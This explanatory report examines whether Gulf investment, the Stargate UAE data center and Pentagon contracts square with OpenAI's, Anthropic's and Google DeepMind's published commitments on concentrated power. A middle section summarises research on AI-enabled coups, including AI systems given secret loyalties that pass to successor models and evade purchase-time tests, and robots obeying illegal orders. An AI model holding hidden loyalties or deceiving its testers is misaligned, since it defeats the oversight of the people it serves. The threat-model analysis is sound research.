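# Gulf State Investment and Defense Contracts as Tests of AI Labs' Stated Values

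## The companies, the Gulf funds and the military buyers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. All three say that reducing the dangers of AI is part of their purpose, which makes them safety-branded labs. Their leaders have warned that advanced AI could concentrate power or be used for repression and war. Since 2024, the three companies have between them taken investment from Gulf monarchies, planned large computing centers in the Gulf and sold models to American military and intelligence agencies.

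Critics call this hypocrisy. The companies answer that the deals serve the mission or that refusing them would let somebody worse take their place. Who is right can differ from deal to deal, depending on who is paying, who controls the payer, what the company had promised and what the contract allows.

### The labs and their safety purposes

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for research. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has since October 2025 controlled a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh the public purpose in its charter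 alongside shareholders' returns. The Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. At the reorganization, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

Campaigners who had fought OpenAI's reorganization said in Not For Private Gain's *November update* that the result was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on the original proposal. Directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they make safety and security decisions, and the Foundation can halt the release of a model. It is debatable whether choosing an investor or taking on an army as a customer counts as a safety and security decision.

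In 2021, seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They wanted a company that gave safety a clearer priority, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. Its directors must balance shareholder interests against its stated purpose, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..."

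Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading with a market value of $1.75 trillion. Shareholders still have little formal power over it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, elects four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three. So no outside investor, from the Gulf or elsewhere, can outvote the founders and the trust. An investor could still have influence in other ways, for instance if the company hopes for its money in the next round. Zinner similarly writes that Anthropic's chip and cloud suppliers, many of which are also shareholders, have rights under their contracts that their shares do not give them. That alone does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure the company.

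Axios rates Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation as a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. That is hard to reconcile with the facts above, since OpenAI Group is also a public benefit corporation and its foundation picks its whole board. This legal form constrains both companies less than its name suggests. Both are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. The form also doesn't rule out any particular investor or customer, so to find such limits one has to look at what the companies have said.

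Google DeepMind has no such charter. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Google merged it with its other main AI research team. It is a division of Alphabet, a conventional corporation, and its safety purpose consists of a research mission to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit and whatever principles Google publishes. Because Alphabet can fund it, it does not need to sell shares to a Gulf fund. Its deals with armed forces and security agencies test its stated values instead.

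### Why frontier models take so much money and power

A lab trains a frontier model by running an enormous amount of text and practice problems through it and gradually adjusting its internal numbers, of which there may be hundreds of billions or more. This takes many thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. Every answer the model then gives users also takes chip time, and working on a task for hours takes far more than answering a single question. The industry calls the chips, power and data centers for all this "compute."

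*The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the one that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing hardware can draw an estimated 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch expects such capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

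Sales do pay for much of this. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. It loses customers to competitors if it orders too little and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. By November 2026, its purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). OpenAI described the same pressure at the end of 2024 in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*: "We once again need to raise more capital than we'd imagined."

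None of this shows that a lab needs *Gulf* capital. In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, collected in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Campbell Hutcheson concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. Three months later, Anthropic's share sale brought in about $117 billion after costs. But a claim of need has to be judged as of the day the company signed, and a company's position in late 2026 is poor evidence of its position a year or two earlier, when it was much smaller.

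The need for electricity also limits where AI data centers can be built. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that 30 gigawatts of AI demand would take about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Those countries could still host a few gigawatt-scale sites. Within the United States, builders favor states like Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and less red tape. The Gulf monarchies also have gas, and their governments can approve a site quickly and help pay for it through state funds.

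### The Gulf funds and who controls them

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. In the Gulf, these funds mostly invest income from oil and gas, and members of the ruling families often chair them.

MGX has bought into more of the leading labs than any other Gulf investor. It is based in Abu Dhabi, the largest and most resource-rich of the seven emirates that make up the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi decided it needed a dedicated vehicle for AI in 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. The founding partners, which launched MGX in 2024, were Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that now leads construction of a very large data center campus there. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports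 that MGX's first fund closed with $49 billion in commitments from investors, $4 billion above its target. MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) and Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of DeepMind.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs both MGX and G42. He is also the UAE's national security adviser, a brother of its president and, since 2023, a deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi. Another brother, Sheikh Mansour, chairs Mubadala. A lab that sells shares to MGX is therefore dealing with a financial investor that wants a return and whose chairman is in charge of the country's national security.

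The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and the emir appoints its board. It has invested in Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Saudi Arabia's main fund is the Public Investment Fund, chaired by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister. The fund backs Humain, a Saudi AI company that has invested in xAI.

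Freedom House, an American organization, scores countries out of 100, with up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. Its reports *United Arab Emirates* (2026), *Qatar* (2026) and *Saudi Arabia* all rate the countries "Not Free."

| Country | Political rights (of 40) | Civil liberties (of 60) | Total (of 100) | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 | 13 | 18 | Seven hereditary rulers, led in practice by Abu Dhabi |
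| Qatar | 7 | 18 | 25 | A hereditary emir |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 8 | 9 | An absolute monarchy, with no elected national officials |

One item in Freedom House's scores measures whether people can express their views on political or other sensitive topics without fear of surveillance or retribution, which is close to what the labs have warned about. Out of four points, the UAE and Saudi Arabia get one each and Qatar gets two. Freedom House describes "pervasive surveillance" in Saudi Arabia and counts at least 356 executions there in 2025, a record.

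CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms, reports in *Middle East and North Africa* that the UAE began a mass trial of 84 people in December 2023. More than 60 of them were activists whom the state was still holding after their earlier sentences had ended. Some defendants received life sentences, and Ahmed Mansoor, the UAE's best-known human rights defender, received a further 15 years. In March 2025 the court rejected the appeals of 53 of those convicted.

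These ratings describe governments and cannot be used to predict what a fund will do with a minority stake in an American company. They are relevant to the deals because the funds answer to those governments, so any profit, influence or computing power a Gulf fund gains goes to rulers whom voters cannot remove.

### The American buyers, Palantir and classified hosting

The US Department of Defense, commonly called the Pentagon, has used the name Department of War since September 2025. It has a central office for buying AI and spreading its use, and the Army, Navy and Air Force also buy their own. Some of the eighteen members of the US intelligence community are part of the department, including the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images. The CIA is separate. A contract with "the Pentagon"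 can therefore include work for organizations whose daily work is surveillance.

A young AI company cannot start selling to such customers right away, because secret work runs on networks separate from the public internet and requires government-approved hosting and staff with security clearances. Palantir has had the approval and the cleared staff for years. It was founded in 2003 and took early money from In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that the CIA set up. Its software combines an organization's scattered records in one system, so that an analyst can search sensor feeds, reports and supply data together, and AI models from other companies can plug into that system. A lab that sells through Palantir may have a contract with Palantir, while Palantir has the contract with the agency. The lab's usage policy, its published rules on what customers may do with its models, then has to be upheld in both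 contracts.

The Pentagon assigns cloud services an Impact Level based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 2 is for public and other low-risk information, Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 is for classified data up to Secret. Top Secret work is done on other systems, which have their own approvals.

An Impact Level indicates how well the hosting protects data, not what the model is used for. A model hosted at Level 6 might summarize maintenance manuals or help pick targets. Classified hosting also makes a lab's own rules harder to enforce. With ordinary customers, a lab can run automatic filters and investigate suspected abuse. On a classified network, it learns only what the customer allows, and only through people with clearances.

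### How a deal can test a stated value

An AI lab can easily say it cares about safety or freedom. Its deals are better evidence of whether it does, because keeping to those values may mean giving up money or a customer.

Judging a deal against a lab's stated values starts with what the lab said before the deal, in a charter, essay, policy or testimony. A pledge to "benefit humanity" is a weak test because it rules out almost nothing. A pledge not to build weapons rules out much more, though people will argue about what a weapon is. The next step is to check the deal's public terms for who gets shares, votes, computing power or access to the models, and what the customer may do with them.

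A deal can affect a lab's stated promise in one of three ways. Suppose a lab has promised to take no money from governments that jail their critics. If it then sells shares to one, it breaks the promise. If it rewrites the promise shortly before the sale, so that such governments are barred only from holding a board seat, it has narrowed the promise to fit the deal. If the promise only ever covered board seats, the sale is compatible with it, whatever one thinks of the sale.

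A company can narrow a promise without being dishonest, because companies write rules early, before they know much, and some of those rules turn out to be bad. It helps to know whether the company announced the change or made it quietly, and whether it had given its current reason before the deal was under discussion. A new reason may still be true, since laws and rivals change, but it deserves more suspicion than one the company had been giving all along. A deal can also be compatible with a lab's stated values simply because the lab promised little.

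The kind of objection also matters. According to Semafor, Anthropic at first ruled out Gulf money "on national security and moral grounds," then backtracked. A security objection can lapse if, for example, the US government approves the arrangement and someone guards the chips, but a moral objection to a government is harder to drop while that government stays as it is. The Freedom House scores of all three countries are unchanged from a year earlier.

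The last check is whether the limits the company announced with the deal later held. A limit can fail because the company relaxes it, because the customer ignores it, or because the customer demands its removal as a condition of the next contract. Outsiders can follow some of this in the Gulf deals through share registers, export licenses and satellite pictures of building sites. They can see much less of what happens on a classified network, so the absence of a reported breach there is weak evidence that none took place.

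## What the companies had said about concentrated power and misuse

The labs and their leaders wrote a good deal about who should control powerful AI before they took Gulf money or sold models to the Pentagon. Some of it is a promise about the company's own conduct, but much of it is prediction or a proposal for what governments should do. Only a promise can be broken by a deal, so a chief executive who predicts that dictators will use AI to spy on their people, and then sells shares to a dictator's fund, has broken no commitment. He does owe an explanation of why he sold them despite his own warning.

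A policy proposal is harder to judge. A company can ask for a law against a practice and continue it until the law passes, because stopping alone may only hand the business to a rival. But companies sometimes act alone. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei describes filters that Anthropic runs to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. On some models, the filters account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. He worries that competitors could save money by dropping theirs, and he thinks government action may be necessary, but Anthropic pays for its filters in the meantime. So the fact that one company can't solve a problem alone doesn't settle whether it should act.

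### Promises from 2014 to 2018

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly required, as conditions of the sale, that Google create an ethics board for the technology and that nobody use it for military or intelligence purposes. Demis Hassabis later talked about the military ban in interviews.

This promise binds Google and covers all work for the military and intelligence agencies of any country, democratic or not, even if the work is harmless. It does not restrict who may own shares. It is hard to enforce because Google has not published the agreement and the people who obtained the promise became Google employees. Its scope has also been unclear since the 2023 merger. Read literally, the promise would now keep Google's frontier models out of the Pentagon altogether, but a narrower reading would cover only what DeepMind had built by itself.

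In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised not to enable uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power." The promise covers AI of any kind, including the models OpenAI sells today, and the word "enable" extends it to what customers do with them. It names no type of government, so it applies equally to power gathered by a king, an elected president or OpenAI itself.

The weak word is "unduly," which OpenAI did not define, so the Charter gives no threshold for when power has become too concentrated. OpenAI was more exact elsewhere in the Charter, where it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead. It suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

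OpenAI would break its Charter, on any fair reading, by helping a ruler spy on his opponents, but probably not by selling him shares, because owning shares is not a use of AI. The Charter comes closest to addressing investment in its passage on conflicts of interest. OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", that it expected to need substantial resources, and that it would always work to minimize conflicts among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. A state fund whose rulers also want data centers and access to models could easily create such a conflict, but OpenAI promised only to minimize conflicts, not to avoid them.

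Probably nobody could take OpenAI to court over the Charter. In a 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI's structure at the time explicitly put all commercial interests below the mission and the Charter. The campaigners warned that the proposed restructuring would not, by default, create an enforceable duty to put the mission first. The final agreements do contain safeguards, such as the foundation's control of the board. Not For Private Gain explained in September 2026 that these are meant to keep the company aligned with its mission, but the mission does not mention concentrated power. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim made a similar complaint about safety, telling Fortune (2026) that neither the foundation's mission nor the company's refers to it explicitly, so "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it."

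Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google listed applications it would not design or deploy, including weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury ..." as well as surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms." Google also said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

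Until Google removed both pledges in 2025, they applied whoever the customer was. They were easier to check than OpenAI's because they specified the conduct rather than its effect on the balance of power. An outsider who saw a contract for a targeting system could say fairly confidently that it broke the rule. For the same reason, the pledges left a lot out. They didn't cover software that helps a secret police force manage its staff, for example, which would make the police stronger but is neither a weapon nor surveillance.

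### Predictions and policy proposals in 2023 and 2024

In *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic predicted that rapid AI progress would disrupt "power structures both within and between nations." It also expected competitive races that could lead "corporations or nations" to deploy untrustworthy AI systems. Even in its optimistic scenario, where making AI safe turns out to be easy, Anthropic counted intentional misuse and shifts in international power among the main remaining risks.

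The warning covers companies and governments of every kind, but it doesn't rule out any conduct. Anthropic wrote that its concerns drive its approach to partnerships, among other things, but it named no partner it would refuse, so it could accept any investor or customer without breaching the document. The closest it came to a promise was a plan to make commitments later about which models it would build and how it would test them.

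Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote about governments more directly in a July 2024 Washington Post op-ed, "Who will control the future of AI?" He described a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies, which would spread the benefits, and an authoritarian version in which hostile governments use AI to cement their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He asked American policymakers for better security at AI companies, much more computing infrastructure, new international institutions, and clear rules on foreign investment, chip exports, and which chips and data could go into data centers abroad.

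All four requests are for government policy, and none restricts OpenAI. The op-ed offers only two options, which makes the Gulf hard to place because the UAE is both an autocracy and an American partner. Altman named Russia and China as the rivals, so a defender of OpenAI's later deals can count the UAE among the allies. But that would sort countries by their relations with America rather than by how they treat their own people.

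Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace," published in October 2024, mostly describes the benefits AI could bring, especially in medicine. In the section on governance, he wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy. He later summarized the warning by saying that authoritarian governments might use powerful AI to repress their citizens in ways that would be extremely hard to reform or overthrow.

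Amodei's remedy was an "entente," a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep the key components from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer other countries a share of the benefits in exchange for their support. This proposal for democratic governments gives a reason to sell AI to the American military. Amodei published it less than a month before Anthropic announced its partnership with Palantir, though negotiations may already have begun. A large data center in an autocracy fits the plan only if the coalition is trying to win that country over.

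The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called Amodei's strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests. He argued that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever wins the race would lose control of the AGI they built. If he is right, a Pentagon contract and a Gulf investment are both objectionable because they speed up the race. That is an objection to the strategy itself and doesn't show that Anthropic has departed from it.

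### What Amodei and Altman wrote in 2026

*The Adolescence of Technology* contains the fullest account of concentrated power by the head of any of these companies. Amodei starts from the fact that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse to be inhumane. AI could remove that limit. He lists four tools that worry him: fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalized propaganda, and strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck." He then ranks the actors who might misuse them, from most to least worrying:

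1. The Chinese Communist Party.
2. Democracies that are competitive in AI.
3. Non-democratic countries with large data centers.
4. AI companies.

He thinks democracies should have AI for defense, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies, but that they should use it in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries." He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a government's own people entirely illegitimate. He wants great caution over fully autonomous weapons, and fears above all that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

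He also doubts that existing law is enough. He writes that the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. Until now nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens.

Gulf states belong in Amodei's third group. He notes that a government could seize the data centers on its territory and use the AI inside for its own ends. He considers this a lesser danger than China because such countries can't develop frontier models themselves. In a footnote, he grants that data centers controlled by companies from democracies might help in the competition with China, and that only very large ones pose much risk. On balance, he advises caution about building very large ones where the rule of law is weaker. His ranking doesn't cover governments that own part of a lab.

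The essay came six months after Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek Gulf investment. By then Anthropic also had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, The Decoder noted in *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. The essay therefore predates only what Anthropic did after January 2026. The Decoder found no fundamental contradiction between the contract and Amodei's red lines, but thought his products could help strengthen autocracy at home. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the essay entirely consistent with what Amodei had said before.

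Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, accused Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while handing AI to "the world's most lethal military machine." The charge fits his remedy better than his account of the danger, which ranks democracies as the second most worrying group. But it does expose a gap in the essay, because Amodei observes that safeguards are eroding in some democracies without saying how much erosion would make him stop supplying one with AI.

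In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI would resist AI's potential to concentrate power "in the hands of the few." This is a softer promise than the one in the 2018 Charter, where OpenAI promised not to enable certain uses. Someone could point to a use and say that OpenAI had enabled it, but it is much less clear what would count as failing to resist a potential. The new document also has no counterpart to the Charter's line about a fiduciary duty to humanity, which Euronews (2026) quoted in comparing the two.

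Altman warns against "a small handful of companies" controlling superintelligence. He proposes giving everyone access to AI and making key decisions about it through democratic processes, and he says building data centers around the world serves universal prosperity. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* objects that this lets OpenAI remain a central provider while presenting itself as a force for decentralization. A similar problem arises in the Gulf, where a data center in Abu Dhabi could give millions of people better access to AI while giving one ruling family more control over it. The wider access would be progress under Altman's principles, which do not address the family's control.

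Amodei returned to the subject later in 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he worried that AI would soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and ending government purchases of Americans' personal data for bulk analysis. He also revised the proposed coalition of democracies so that less democratic countries could join if they met its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. These too are proposals for legislators and diplomats. A Gulf state that wanted chips under this plan would first have to change how it treats its critics, but Amodei doesn't say whether a company should ask for the same change before taking the state's money.

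Amodei and Altman both give a reason for making fewer fixed promises. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly drawn lines in its voluntary safety rules that seemed important beforehand and silly in retrospect. Altman recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, and calls that worry misplaced. But flexible commitments also make it harder to show that a company has broken one.

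### Two readings of the danger

Some of these statements warn about anyone who gathers too much power, while others warn mainly about authoritarian states. This difference affects whether a Gulf investment or an American defense contract conflicts with a company's stated values.

| Statement | Kind | Whose conduct or power is at issue | A Gulf fund buys shares | The US military buys models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
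| DeepMind sale conditions (2014) | Promise | Any military or intelligence agency | Allowed | Excluded |
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Promise | Anyone, including OpenAI | Allowed if OpenAI minimizes conflicts of interest | Allowed unless a use harms humanity or unduly concentrates power |
| Google's AI Principles (2018) | Promise | Any customer | Allowed | Weapons and abusive surveillance excluded |
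| *Core views* (2023) | Prediction | Companies and nations generally | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Altman's op-ed (2024) | Prediction and policy proposal | Authoritarian states | Depends on whether the Gulf counts as allied | Supported |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) | Prediction and policy proposal | Mainly authoritarian states | In tension with the warning | Supported |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) | Prediction and policy proposal | Autocracies, democracies and AI companies | Not addressed, but caution about very large data centers | Supported within limits |
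| *Our principles* (2026) | Vague promise | "The few," chiefly AI companies | Not addressed | Not addressed |

On a narrow reading, the danger is authoritarian government, so selling shares to an Abu Dhabi fund needs defending and arming the Pentagon is part of the solution. On a broader reading, the danger is any small group with unchecked power, and the Pentagon contract deserves the closer look because the United States has the world's strongest military and hosts the leading AI companies. Whoever captured its government with the help of AI would gain far more than a Gulf ruler could. Critics apply a double standard if they use the broad reading against the Pentagon deals and the narrow one against the Gulf deals. A company does the same if it defends its Pentagon deals with the narrow reading and its Gulf deals with the broad one.

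### How AI could help a small group seize power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the broad reading, starting from the observation that even dictators rely on other people. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove this protection, and the report describes three ways this could happen.

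An AI workforce might be openly loyal to one leader. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers. Their makers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but give no clear guidance on which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes obey illegal orders.

AI systems might also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could tell its research systems to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, which the military would eventually buy. Testing the systems at purchase might be too late, because they could already be good at passing tests.

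Finally, a few people might get exclusive access to capabilities such as superhuman hacking, weapons design or political strategy. They could take over the military's robots or quickly build new ones in secret. They might not need many, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. A president could also take control without force, using AI advisers to win elections, find legal loopholes and wear down the courts and legislature.

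All this reasoning is about possible futures, and the scenarios are invented. In April 2025, Forethought said the dangers depended on AI far more capable than any that then existed. AI's hacking abilities have since come closest to what Forethought described. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2026 post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, argues that as rival labs catch up with its hacking abilities, smaller groups will be able to disrupt a country's infrastructure. But disrupting a country is much easier than governing it afterward. And if many groups, including the defenders, have the same abilities, nobody has exclusive access to them.

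### Which features of a state deal would matter most

By this analysis, the amount of money matters less than what the buyer gets to control. A minority shareholder receives a share of the profits, but that does not by itself give it a loyal AI workforce, a chance to plant secret loyalties or capabilities that others lack. A stake would be more worrying if it came with a board seat, early access to unreleased models or a say in where the lab builds.

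A data center gives the host more. Chips without a frontier model are of limited use for seizing power. But if the lab also stores its model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) there, a government that took over the building might be able to run many copies without the lab's safeguards. The risk depends on who holds the weights, how well they are protected and how large the site is. A monarch is already in charge and needs no coup, so the danger in a monarchy is that AI would replace the police and soldiers who might one day refuse his orders.

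Forethought recommends writing limits into the terms of service for defense contracts. A rule that AI must follow the law would prevent many steps toward a coup, but Forethought warns that others, including inserting secret loyalties into AI systems, may be legal and need separate bans. It also recommends that several people share command of military AI and that outsiders be able to see how the military uses it.

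The report recommends that militaries buy from several independent AI developers, so that no single company's hidden loyalties could decide the outcome. This supports safety-branded labs selling to the Pentagon, because each one that refuses leaves fewer suppliers to check one another. But the argument holds only if the suppliers keep their limits on use. Forethought counts on contracts partly because a government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself. That protection is weaker when the government can threaten to punish a supplier that rejects new terms, or turn to a competitor that asks for fewer limits.

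## OpenAI's data center and investors in the United Arab Emirates

Abu Dhabi is both an investor in OpenAI and the host of its planned Gulf data center. MGX owns shares in OpenAI, and G42 is building the data center, a one-gigawatt computing cluster called Stargate UAE. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42.

### G42's Chinese suppliers and the Microsoft deal

In October 2023, OpenAI and G42 announced their first partnership, to bring OpenAI's models to businesses in the UAE and the surrounding region. G42 still used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese technology company that the US government treats as a security threat. It had set up a Covid testing laboratory with BGI, a Chinese genetics company, and its investment arm owned shares in TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. American officials feared that technology sold to G42 would end up helping China. In January 2024, the chair of the House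 of Representatives' committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42. G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government.

G42 decided that it needed American chips more than Chinese partners, so it removed its Huawei equipment and gave up its Chinese shareholdings, though another investment firm under Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly took over the fund that had held them. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. Microsoft also got the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The two companies made an assurance agreement in consultation with the US and UAE governments. It sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech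 Partnership*.

OpenAI deserves little credit for G42's break with Huawei, since it had signed with the Emirati company beforehand. But the episode supports an argument that OpenAI and the Trump administration made later, because G42 did drop a Chinese supplier to get American technology.

### MGX's shares in OpenAI and its part in Stargate

MGX bought into OpenAI in October 2024, in a funding round that raised $6.6 billion. It bought more in October 2025, when current and former employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. After OpenAI reorganized that month, MGX's stake was part of the roughly 47% not held by the Foundation or Microsoft. The stake gives MGX no say over the board, which the Foundation appoints.

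In January 2025, MGX also became one of the four initial equity investors in Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers for OpenAI in the United States. The other three were OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. MGX had already joined Microsoft, BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners in September 2024 to launch a data center fund that could invest $100 billion, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*.

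MGX helps pay for both OpenAI's research and the buildings OpenAI needs. Neither role lets it give OpenAI orders, but OpenAI has a reason to keep MGX happy.

### What the partners agreed in May 2025

President Trump and UAE President Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled the larger campus in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The plan was for five gigawatts of data centers on ten square miles, powered by nuclear, solar and gas energy. G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. The two governments reserved its computing power for large US cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

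A week later, OpenAI announced that Stargate UAE would be the campus's first gigawatt. G42 builds it, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco supplies networking and security equipment. SoftBank is also a partner. The cluster will cost $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times.

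G42 (2025) described the whole gigawatt as "being built by G42 for OpenAI," which would give OpenAI a fifth of the planned campus. But the announcements did not include a lease or a minimum amount that OpenAI must rent. Some of the work will also be for customers in the UAE. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. The Emirati state is therefore host, investor and prospective customer.

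Ownership of the chips is less clear. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries under G42's own export license would bring the first 200 megawatts online. This suggests OpenAI is renting at least some of the hardware as well as the building.

### How many chips the site could run

The number of chips a site can run is roughly its total power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the cooling. Nvidia's GB300 system, the type in G42's license, puts 72 AI chips in a rack that draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.94 kilowatts per chip. Networking and storage bring this to about 2.05 kilowatts. In a hot climate, cooling and electrical losses might add another fifth, for a total of about 2.5 kilowatts per chip.

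For the first phase, that gives 200,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.5 kilowatts per processor = 80,000 processors. The same division gives the other processor counts below. The last column compares the power left for computing equipment with the 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle, Anthropic's site in Indiana.

| Site power | GB300 processors | Computing power compared with New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| 200 megawatts | 80,000 | About a sixth |
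| 1 gigawatt | 400,000 | About four-fifths |
| 5 gigawatts | 2,000,000 | About four times |

If G42's megawatts cover only computing equipment and not cooling, all these figures should be about a fifth higher. Newer chips draw more power, so fewer would fit, but each would do more work.

Stargate UAE would thus be comparable in size to the biggest American sites of 2026, and the full campus would be far larger than any of them. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the campus at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. But American companies are building too, so a five-gigawatt campus may not be unusually large by the time G42 finishes it.

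### From quotas to license-free chips

From October 2023, American exporters needed a license to send leading AI chips to the UAE. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted the world's countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely, while countries under US arms embargoes, including China, could not buy them. All other countries, including the UAE, could buy chips up to a quota.

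The standard quota through 2027 was equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s, its leading chip of 2023, per country, and each newer chip counted as several H100s. A company that passed a security review could install the equivalent of up to roughly 320,000 H100s in one country. American cloud companies could get a separate approval that required them to keep at least half their computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country of the middle group. The rule also put the weights of the most capable closed models under export control for the first time.

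A GB300 processor has at least the computing power of two H100s, so 400,000 of them would have been well over the limit for a single company. The full Stargate UAE probably could not have opened under this rule before 2028, although its first 200 megawatts might have been allowed.

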